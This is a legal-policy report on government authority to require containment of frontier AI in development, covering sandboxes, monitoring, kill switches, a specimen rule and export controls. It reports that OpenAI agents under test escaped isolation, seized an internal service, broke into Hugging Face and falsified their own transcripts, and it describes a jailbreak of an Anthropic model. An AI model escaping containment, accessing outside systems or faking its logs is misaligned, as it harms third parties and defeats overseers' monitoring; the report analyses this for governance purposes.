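# Does government have the legal authority to require containment of advanced AI during development?

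## What would a containment requirement demand, and what authority does it need?

Containment, in AI development, means the measures that keep a model in training, testing or internal use from reaching or affecting systems that its developer has not authorised. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, run those models well before releasing them. The models write and execute code, are tested for hacking skill and do work for the company's own staff. Most of these companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, are based in the United States, and each has largely decided for itself how tightly to contain its models. In July 2026, OpenAI models under evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The incident made containment a public issue and raised the question of whether a government can tell a private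 company how to contain an unreleased model, and enforce the instruction.

### The usual parts of containment

Isolation is the most familiar part of containment. A developer runs the model inside a sandbox, a closed computing environment where it can execute code without accessing the underlying machine. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three nested barriers: sandboxes that restrict the model's privileges, virtual machines that separate its workload from the physical computer, and a perimeter that keeps the whole cluster of machines off the internet.

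A model with a valid password or access token can enter an outside system without breaking in, so developers also limit the credentials within its reach. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI cut back standing privileges (access rights that are always active) and removed shared services that might be vulnerable. The model's weights, the numbers that training produces, need their own protection because anyone with a copy can run the model outside every barrier. Most weight security is designed to stop outside thieves, but it also keeps a model from escaping by copying itself.

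Monitoring is meant to catch what the barriers miss. OpenAI's system, as Help Net Security described it in August, inspects activity at every token (a word or fragment of a word) the model produces and passes suspicious cases to automated investigators. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. For likely violations of critical security boundaries, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false, and they are supposed to pause the activity if they cannot. Monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power used by the monitored work, which raises a company's costs relative to rivals that do not do the same.

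A containment requirement would also demand the ability to stop a system. OpenAI's *Control Room*, a post of November 2026, describes a central switch for the company's research systems. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that each research job carries an identity number, which the software that generates the model's output checks with Control Room. Once Control Room has marked a job as terminated, output ends within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, the software refuses every request. But the 35 seconds run from the decision to stop, which under the August targets could come an hour after the first sign of trouble.

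All of this is one company's account of its own systems. A containment standard would set a level of containment that a developer must meet and that someone else can check. Engineers have not settled on one. In TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, the chief executive of Coder, a software vendor, reviewed the main security catalogues and found almost nothing that scores how well a single sandbox contains an AI agent. The chief executive prefers a draft taxonomy from March 2026, still under community review, which divides a sandbox into seven layers and grades the strength of each from 0 to 4. At grade 1, the program inside the sandbox can ignore the control. At grade 2 it cannot, but a human operator could still reconfigure the control. At grade 3, the core of the operating system enforces the control, and nobody can reverse it once it is in place. A regulator could in principle write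 "grade 3 on the network layer" into a rule, and an inspector could test for it, but a draft favored by one vendor is not yet an agreed standard.

Containment is different from safeguards against misuse by customers, though people often confuse the two. Those safeguards (training a model to refuse harmful requests, content filters, restrictions on use) protect others from the model's users, and developers often remove them for internal use. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, note that companies use "helpful-only" versions for research, which comply with any request. Containment is also different from pre-release testing, which measures what a model can do and informs the decision to release it. Containment governs the conditions in which the developer runs the test, and a law can require the test without regulating those conditions.

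OpenAI also separates containment from alignment, which means training a model not to attempt unauthorised actions. Its September 2026 guidelines treat alignment training, containment and monitoring as three pillars, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. A legal definition of containment should probably include monitoring, because an inspector would have to rely mostly on the logs.

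### Why the stage matters

Containment applies before release, but most product law begins at release or sale. Kwon and Casper trace this mismatch to assumptions that AI regulation took from product regulation: a company finishes developing a product before deploying it, the risk comes from use outside the company, and duties therefore begin when the product enters the market.

Frontier models fit these assumptions badly. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that if a model acquires dangerous properties, it will probably do so during training, when those properties are hardest to detect. OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with the models' capability. A month earlier, it reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that limited internal use of one long-running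 model had revealed failures that its pre-deployment evaluations missed, and that it had paused access. A law that applied only from release would have come too late to address those failures.

Lawyers find internal deployment the hardest stage to classify. It means the use of a model inside the company that built it, whether or not the company ever releases it. Kwon and Casper distinguish it from development, when people are still building the model and it does no real work yet. An internally deployed model may change the company's experimental code, launch training runs and call on other AI systems, which goes well beyond what a customer's chatbot can do. Internal deployment may also have no clear start date, because researchers try a model and gradually come to rely on it, so a duty that attaches "on deployment" may never attach. Outsiders can't see this use, so regulators don't get the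 steady stream of complaints and findings that users, researchers and competitors produce about released models.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) described governance of internal deployment as seemingly absent. Newer laws in California and New York have since mentioned internal use, but the emphasis is still on release, and companies' compliance documents reflect this. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the company's legal duties in California and the European Union, covers the risks of externally deployed models but covers those of internal models only "in some cases".

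Congress can write statutes that let regulators see a hazard early, and it has done so for nuclear power and drugs. Kwon and Casper point out that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors at nuclear plants with real-time access to monitoring data, and that the Food and Drug Administration receives trial protocols from drug companies before and during testing.

### A specimen rule

It is easier to judge whether government has the legal power to impose a specific rule than to judge whether it can require "containment" in general. The rule below is an example written for this report, and no legislature has proposed it. In the rule, "dangerous capabilities" means the ability to carry out cyberattacks, help build weapons of mass destruction or evade human control.

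A containment requirement could cover any company that has spent more than $1 billion on AI development in the past 36 months. The company would be allowed to test an unreleased model for dangerous capabilities only in an environment that has no route to the internet, no working credentials for any outside system, and a shutdown control that the model cannot reach. Before the test, an agency-approved assessor would have to try to break that isolation and certify in writing that it held. The agency's inspectors could examine the environment and its logs at any time. If an unreleased model in training, testing or internal use reached an unauthorised system, the company would have to report the event to the agency within 72 hours. The agency could order the company to suspend training, testing or use of the model until the company restored isolation, and could fine a company that broke the rule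 up to $1 million a day.

The numbers have precedents in state and federal legislation. The spending threshold follows the definition of a "large frontier developer" in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a pending bill that also sets a revenue test. The 72-hour deadline matches the one in New York's RAISE Act, as Kwon and Casper describe it; California allows 15 days for most incidents. The fine comes from a 2025 bill in Congress that set a minimum of $1 million a day, Biometric Update reported.

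The rule applies to companies, whereas many AI laws apply to models above a threshold of training compute (the total number of calculations used to train a model). Ball and Ramakrishnan argue for regulating companies. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024, outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics while almost certainly falling below the usual threshold, and there is no agreement on whether failed training runs or machine-generated training data should count towards the total. A threshold is also a problem for containment during development, because a model halfway through training may not yet have used enough compute to be covered.

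Sentence 1 requires little that the industry would call impossible. OpenAI says it now regards training without live internet access as the responsible approach. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further, saying structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) continues. The specimen rule adds an outsider who can check the isolation and halt the work.

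It has weak points that a real statute would have to address. Total isolation makes sense for a test but very little sense for internal deployment, where the model's whole value lies in its access to live code and infrastructure. Sentence 1 therefore covers only tests, while sentences 3 and 4 extend to training and internal use. A fuller regime would need graded requirements, perhaps like the hazard levels in *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), which borrows from the categories for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories. The phrase "reaches a system" would also cause trouble, because nobody can enforce a duty until its key terms are defined. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) gives the example of a 2022 US law on cyber incident reporting. Four years after Congress passed it, officials still had no settled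 definition of the incidents that companies must report.

### Six elements of authority

To put the specimen rule into force, a government needs six things.

| Element | What it allows | Where the specimen rule depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Legal reach over unreleased models | Regulating a model that nobody has sold or released | "Unreleased model" in sentences 1 and 3; "training, testing or use" in sentence 4 |
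| Power to make binding rules | Imposing isolation and reporting as duties, where guidance could only recommend them | Sentences 1 and 3 |
| Power to inspect | Sending in assessors and reading logs without the company's consent | Sentence 2 |
| Power to order a stop | Halting a run or a use before harm occurs | First half of sentence 4 |
| Power to punish | Making a breach cost more than compliance | Second half of sentence 4 |
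| Staff and access | Judging whether an assessor's certificate is worth anything | Sentence 2 directly, and every other sentence in practice |

Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, studied seven US security regimes, in sectors that included nuclear power, chemicals and health care. Their list is similar but shorter, with four foundations: institutional capacity, requirements, verification and enforcement. Where one of these was weak, fewer companies complied and security had more gaps. Their subject was security in general, including theft and misuse. A list for containment should include legal reach as a separate item, because so many AI rules begin to apply at release. It should also list stopping and punishing separately, because a regulator can issue a stop order before anything goes wrong but a fine only afterward.

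No agency will issue a stop order as quickly as a 35-second switch works, and a model that has found a way out may finish what it is doing long before an official signs the order. An agency could more realistically use the order to keep a training run off until someone has repaired the isolation and someone else has checked the repair.

The elements also depend on one another. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which a regulator may demand documents only from companies under its jurisdiction, yet needs the documents to learn which companies those are. A spending threshold eases that problem because a company's spending is easier to discover than the properties of a secret model, but the agency still would not know what the company is running. A lack of staff can also weaken the other elements. The Institute for Security and Technology examined a proposed federal scheme in which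 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, would have to evaluate each model before release. CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline the developer could go ahead. The scheme would therefore hold back only as many models as CAISI had the people and tools to examine.

### Where American public bodies get these powers

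A US federal agency has only the powers that Congress has given it by statute, so an official who wants to order a laboratory to change its practices must cite a provision that permits the order, however alarming those practices are. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, as summarised by the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), would be one such provision. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a developer's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model after a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. This would supply both legal reach and a power to stop. Without such a provision, an agency can ask, advise and negotiate, but it cannot order a developer to stop.

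The President cannot fill the gap just by signing an order. *Executive Orders*, a report by the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, states that a presidential directive has legal effect only if it is based on one of the President's own powers. Those powers come from the Constitution or a statute. Another of the Service's reports with the same main title quotes a long-accepted description of executive orders, that they generally direct officials and agencies and usually affect private individuals only indirectly. The Conference Board, a business research group, gives an example of an order that did bind private parties. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, President George H. W. Bush banned financial transactions with Iraq, which a 1977 statute on economic emergencies allowed him to do.

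President Truman had no such statute when he seized the country's steel mills during the Korean War, and in 1952 the Supreme Court ruled against him in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer*. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cites that case for the limits on executive orders that apply to private parties. Cato allows for orders that rest on the President's core powers in defence and foreign affairs, so a national-security argument for containment has some chance, though Truman lost even during a war. An executive order that imposed the specimen rule without a statute would be open to the same challenge.

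Even an agency with statutory authority must normally follow a public procedure before it can impose binding rules. Under section 553 of title 5 of the US Code, it publishes a proposed rule, takes written public comments, responds to the significant ones and publishes a final rule. This often takes a year or more, and companies can then challenge the rule in court. The U.S. House bill would require the same procedure for its regulations but give officials only 180 days for the first of them. Congress exempted military and foreign affairs functions from section 553, and an agency can skip the comment stage for good cause, such as an emergency. Guidance documents don't need a comment period either, but a company can ignore guidance without breaking the law.

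State legislatures need no grant from Congress to regulate companies that do business in their territory. But Congress can preempt, or displace, state law because the Constitution makes federal law supreme. It can preempt a whole field or a narrow part of one. According to PolicyRisk, H.R. 9925, a pending House bill, would bar states from placing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting, but would let states enforce general laws that do not single developers out. Congress could therefore preempt sentences 2 and 3 of the specimen rule even after a state had enacted it.

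## What did the law require when containment failed in 2026?

OpenAI did not need government approval to run the test during which its models broke into Hugging Face. California officials later concluded that the company had no duty to report the break-in, which it disclosed voluntarily. Most of what the public knows comes from OpenAI's technical report and an outside review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, both released on 26 August 2026.

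### What happened, and when

The test, called ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI ran it on GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which is available to customers, and on a research model it never planned to release. OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Each model ran as many agents, separate copies that each had their own tools and task.

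METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated with one another although OpenAI meant to keep them isolated. About 700 of them joined the attack. The reviewers spent six days at OpenAI, which limited them to events between 26 June and 13 July and excluded its own investigation from their review. The evidence for when OpenAI's staff noticed things therefore relies mainly on the company's own account.

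| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training runs get unauthorised internet access, and others use strangers' Hugging Face accounts. An internal team notices some of the unauthorised access. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. On-call staff trace it to an ExploitGym run and advise that the run need not stop. |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken administrator-level control of an internal service. They take it offline. |
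| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber evaluations. |
| 8 July | Agents under test reach the public internet. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who was behind it. |
| 19 July | A new alert prompts OpenAI to investigate. |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds the link and tells Hugging Face. |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role publicly. |

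OpenAI notified Hugging Face nine days after the first break-in there. By then Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and stopped it without help. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

### Duties before and during the test

The closest thing to a containment rule in force in July 2026 was California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January. According to AGORA's copy of *California SB 53* (2025), a large frontier developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model in internal use gets around oversight. The company decides what the framework says about isolation. A developer that departs from its framework breaks the law, but a vague framework is hard to violate. The Act also requires a public report on each new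 model, but only when the company makes the model available for outsiders to use, so a research prototype that isn't released doesn't trigger that duty.

SB 53 did not require a regulator or auditor to examine the test environment before the test. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required annual outside audits and a kill switch, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that he believes it would have covered the incident. That is hard to judge because an annual audit can easily miss a weakness in one test environment. The specimen rule is stricter on this point because it would have required an assessor to attack this environment before the test. The assessor would probably have refused to certify it because OpenAI had kept a controlled outside connection for downloading software.

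Once the test was running, OpenAI had no outside monitoring standard to meet. SB 53 requires a company to describe how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, but sets no deadline for noticing one and no rule for when to stop a run. The decision on 27 June to let the evaluation continue was therefore the company's alone. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring system it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

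Detection also helps only if someone acts on it. In a lawsuit filed in November, California alleges that a model in a training run left its sandbox on 20 September and reached an outside chatbot. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the state says OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for two more hours before human reviewers intervened. No court has tested the allegation. If it is accurate, OpenAI missed its own 30-minute target for pausing a run after a serious alert.

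The specimen rule would have made the biggest difference in May. Its 72-hour reporting duty covers training as well as testing, so OpenAI would have had to report to an agency by about 29 May, six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The agency could then have suspended the work until OpenAI repaired the isolation. This assumes that the staff who saw the unauthorised access would have recognised it as reportable. OpenAI says that even in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the agents' communications.

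### Was the incident reportable?

SB 53 requires a frontier developer to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The Act lists four kinds of incident, and three of them require actual harm:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the Act defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident;
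- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury.

Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, and nobody has estimated the damage at close to $1 billion. Under the law, even a complete loss of control did not count by itself.

That leaves the fourth kind, which requires the model to have used "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring" of that developer. Deception does not count if it happened in an evaluation meant to provoke it, and the incident must also show a material increase in catastrophic risk. In July, Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined these conditions in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* for the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group. They found each one uncertain and concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report.

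The public accounts did not make clear whether the agents had tried to hide anything. A month later, METR's review found that agents had researched ways to falsify, edit or delete the transcripts of their own actions because they mistakenly expected OpenAI's automated scorer to check them. About 7% of the transcripts that the reviewers evaluated contained falsified passages, all small in scale. OpenAI could reply that the agents were cheating on a test, not subverting its monitoring. But staff also rely on transcripts to find out what an agent did, so a false transcript undermines monitoring whatever the agent's purpose. The deception condition therefore looks easier to meet now than it did in July.

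Accounts differ on whether a failure during an evaluation can count as a reportable incident. *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, a July report by the San Francisco public broadcaster KQED, described the Act as expressly excluding the kind of evaluation that OpenAI was running. The statute excludes only an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deceiving the developer to get around its controls. ExploitGym tests hacking skill, and as Arnold and Llerena point out, nobody appears to have designed it to elicit deception or to include an attack on a real company. The exclusion also appears only in the fourth category, so a developer would have to report a loss of control that injured someone even if it happened during a test.

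Arnold and Llerena considered catastrophic risk the hardest condition to satisfy. The attack caused limited financial harm and no injuries, far short of the mass casualties or billion-dollar losses in the Act's definition. A regulator who wanted the report could still have made a respectable case for it. The Act names two routes to catastrophe that closely match what happened: a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and a model evading its developer's control. The fourth category also requires only that the incident demonstrate increased risk, and 700 agents breaking into a company's production systems is at least some evidence of that.

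Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's regulator, the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. METR published its evidence of falsified transcripts 16 days later. New York and Illinois use the same definition in their frontier AI laws, so the same doubts would arise there.

A mandatory report would have added little, because OpenAI's public post of 21 July already contained more than such a report must include. A report need only give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened and whether it involved internal use. The report would also have been exempt from California's public records law, and the Act's reporting section does not require the company to tell the victim or the public. A company that discovers an imminent risk of death or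 serious injury must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours, but it need not tell the people whose systems its model entered.

Other notification laws were also a poor fit. KQED noted that California requires hacked companies to disclose data breaches, which puts the duty to report on the victim. The scope of the 2022 federal incident-reporting law was still unsettled. According to KQED, OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities. The FBI declined to comment in July when The National (2026) asked whether OpenAI had disclosed the matter to federal authorities.

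Arnold and Llerena mainly criticize the definition as circular. A company often can't tell whether an incident involved deception or showed increased risk until after an investigation, yet it has no duty to tell the government until it knows. They would base the duty on things a company can see immediately, such as an unexpected event or a security failure. A brief notice could come first and a fuller report later, and the agency would need investigative powers to get the rest. The Office of Emergency Services has defended the narrow approach, telling Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". The concern about volume is fair, but it does little to justify leaving out a case in which an unreleased model broke into another company.

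### Other companies and other incidents

The gap extended beyond OpenAI. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar failures within days, and none triggered California's law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Mission Local reported that in both cases models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' production systems. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reported that Anthropic's incidents dated back to April. Anthropic disclosed them on 30 July, so the public learned of the earliest at least three months after it happened. KQED reported in July that Google DeepMind had revealed no comparable event, but cautioned that this did not mean it had none.

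METR had documented 44 incidents at major developers by the time The Decoder published *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Some involved agents that faked results or acted against their users' intentions, so not all 44 were containment failures.

OpenAI's own numbers best show how much voluntary disclosure leaves out. California's complaint says the company had publicly reported 27 loss-of-control incidents by mid-November but had told the attorney general's investigators of more than 80. The count covers cases in which OpenAI said it lost control of agents during testing, not confirmed cyberattacks. If the complaint is right, about two-thirds of the known cases were missing from the public record until a state with investigative powers asked about them.

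### Why the federal hacking law fits poorly

If a person had broken into Hugging Face this way, prosecutors would use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, told KQED that if a foreign state had done the same thing deliberately, people would call it cyber-espionage and expect an indictment or sanctions.

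The Act is difficult to apply because its main hacking offences require someone to access a computer without authorisation and to do so intentionally or knowingly. A court can't convict a model, so a prosecutor would have to show that an employee or the company had that state of mind. OpenAI's staff told the models to hack, but only the targets in the test. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said that "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. But these offences don't require malice, since someone who breaks into a computer out of curiosity still does so intentionally.

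A prosecutor's best evidence would be the warnings in May, June and early July, after which OpenAI resumed its evaluations. They might show that the company was reckless. But the Act punishes recklessness only when it causes damage after an intentional break-in, so the prosecutor would still have to prove that someone intended the access. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew whose models were responsible.

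The same problem affects a victim who wants to sue. The Act lets people recover some losses from hacking, but they must first prove that someone violated it, and it bars claims for the negligent design of software. An ordinary negligence claim under state law would suit Hugging Face better, because the question would be whether OpenAI took reasonable care. The earlier warnings would greatly help that claim. Damages would be the obstacle, because courts are often reluctant to compensate purely financial losses in negligence cases. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed only five customer datasets, according to IBTimes UK, so its largest costs may be for investigation and repair. Owners of the other accounts the agents used could bring similar claims, probably for smaller sums.

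### The lawsuits so far

An advocacy group and two state attorneys general have sued OpenAI over the incident, although the agents hacked none of them. The group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, filed in San Francisco on 29 September. It relies on California's computer-crime statute and Unfair Competition Law, according to National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks*. It wants a court to bar OpenAI's agents from entering other people's systems without permission and to order changes in how the company develops models. The group claims it was harmed because it had to divert resources to educating regulators and the public about the hack, according to ABC News' *AI safety group sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). The court may have to decide whether that is enough to let the group sue. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

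In August, a coalition of state attorneys general sent OpenAI a letter demanding that it stop the testing that had led to the hack, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, put the coalition at 15 states. The letter had no binding force. Alabama then opened an investigation under its consumer-protection law, and Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without safety guardrails approved by a third party. Such an order would in effect impose part of a containment regime that no legislature had enacted.

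California filed the most detailed case on 16 November. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, Attorney General Rob Bonta makes two claims. He alleges that OpenAI violated the Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about the safety of its testing and allowing agents to enter other parties' systems. He also alleges that the testing is a public nuisance, the legal term for conduct that harms a whole community. The nuisance claim avoids some of the difficulties of the hacking statute because it concerns the danger that unsafe testing creates, regardless of intent. But the court would have to weigh potential harm across the internet against the social value of the testing, and judges are not usually asked to do that for AI research.

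OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). It is unclear how well this would work as a defence, but it points to a real limit of litigation, because an injunction would bind OpenAI without restricting how its competitors test.

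No court had ruled on California's claims when the press reported the filing. The state seeks penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the total would be $400,000, less than half of one day's maximum fine under the specimen rule. A court could also count violations in a way that produces a much larger total. Bonta has also asked the court to take away any profits from the alleged misconduct and to order changes in how OpenAI tests its models. Either could cost the company far more than the penalties.

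## Can export controls be used to impose containment?

The lawsuits against OpenAI could take years to produce an order. A month before the Hugging Face attack, the US government forced a frontier model offline in a single evening without going to court. It used export-control law, which governs who may receive sensitive American technology. The dispute was about misuse by customers, and the developer, Anthropic, had already released the model. But this is the only time the government has forced a frontier model offline, so it is the best evidence of how far the government could use the same law to require containment.

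### The order against Anthropic

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was open to the public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work. On 12 June, the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (Bloomberg, carried by News Times, 2026), Anthropic needed a licence to export or transfer either model to any destination worldwide or to any "foreign person", wherever located. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company disobeyed.

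These rules define a foreign person as anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. The order therefore applied to both a customer in Paris and an Anthropic engineer in San Francisco on a work visa. Americans could legally have kept using both models. But Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

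The two sides disagree about what prompted the order. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the government's side as told by David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. Sacks said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. He said the jailbreak gave users the "operability of a cyber weapon".

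Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the jailbreak as narrow and the vulnerabilities as minor and previously known. The company later tested eight other models, including its much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and reported that all of them could produce the exploit demonstration. If that is right, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to limit what attackers could do. But Anthropic ran the test itself, and the government has not published its evidence.

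Lutnick's letter gave a different reason. He wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Some observers suspected retaliation, because Anthropic had refused earlier in the year to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Jeffrey Kessler runs the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls. He told a House committee in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", S&P Global (2026) reported.

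Commerce lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to named organisations and to its own foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, an automated filter that it says blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. According to Frenkel and Swanson, Lutnick wrote in his letter that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols and standards for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce reserved the right to reconsider if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

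The detailed terms remain secret. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*, a commentary by the law firm Spencer Fane, points out that the letter contains no criteria for reimposing the controls and gives Anthropic no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

### How the legal mechanism works

BIS implements the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 through the Export Administration Regulations, which cover physical goods, software and "technology". The Act defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use an item. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item, its destination, its recipient and its intended use.

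BIS usually sets these requirements in published rules, but it can also send an is-informed letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction and takes effect at once. BIS doesn't need to go through notice and comment, because Congress exempted export-control functions from it. Kessler testified that the letters also don't need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that Commerce has often used such letters to restrict sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. The Anthropic letter instead covered every foreign person in the world.

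The regulations can also apply inside the United States. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign national there, including one of its own engineers, the law treats the release as a "deemed export" to that person's home country.

Lutnick cited two provisions. One, section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, authorises interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. It suits a new kind of product and isn't limited to particular countries. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power. The controls apply to technologies that several departments have identified together. Kessler said that the Anthropic letter had no interagency review, so it is unclear whether officials had ever identified AI models in this way.

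He also cited section 744.22 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which allows BIS to require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will end up with military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave this concern a factual basis. But it found no precedent for using the provision to restrict every foreign person regardless of country or purpose. The government could argue that a user anywhere might pass the technology on to Chinese or Russian intelligence. But if courts accepted that argument, the list of countries in section 744.22 would hardly limit BIS's power to require licences.

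### Is using a model an export?

Both provisions apply to exports and transfers. When customers use Fable 5, they send a prompt to a server and receive an answer, but the model stays on the server. The order was therefore lawful only if this exchange, or some part of it, counts as an export.

Rozenshtein, a law professor, considers the government's authority plausible, but says it depends on what the government is controlling. The easiest case is the model's weights, which are the technology itself. Giving them to a foreign employee would probably be a deemed export. A control on weights alone would not have affected customers, who never receive the weights.

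The government could instead try to control the model's outputs. Export rules already cover some equipment and software for conducting cyberattacks. If a model gives a foreign user information necessary to develop or use such tools, the answer could be controlled technology, and sending it would be an export. Rozenshtein thinks this is arguable, but he is much more doubtful that remote access alone is an export. If only the outputs are exports, the government would have to justify a ban on all foreign access as a precaution, by arguing that Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to stop the dangerous answers. The legality of the order would then depend partly on how serious the Amazon jailbreak was, which the two sides dispute.

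Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that access alone is not an export. The deemed-export rule requires a "release" of technology or source code. In 2016, BIS said that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and that potential access is not a release because it does not reveal the underlying technology. Fable's users do not see its weights, architecture or source code.

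The government's best reply is distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and uses the answers to train another model. Anthropic has warned that Chinese companies do this to its models. The essay responds by comparing model access to object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. The regulations exclude object code from deemed exports, even though an engineer can sometimes, with difficulty, reconstruct the human-readable source code from it. By the same reasoning, access to a model should not count as a release just because someone could distill it. This is a good argument about foreign nationals inside the United States, but it is weaker for users abroad, because sending object code out of the country is still an export. The stronger argument for those users is that the model never leaves the United States.

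The essay also casts doubt on whether the output theory can justify this order. Lutnick's letter named the models but did not mention their outputs or specify which controlled items those outputs would help someone make. The theory might support a narrower order against specific kinds of answers.

BIS's past positions are another problem for the government. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which BIS treated remote access to cloud software as outside export controls. All three were still on BIS's website in June 2026. An agency can change its interpretation, but companies had relied on this one for years.

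### What Congress and BIS have done about remote access

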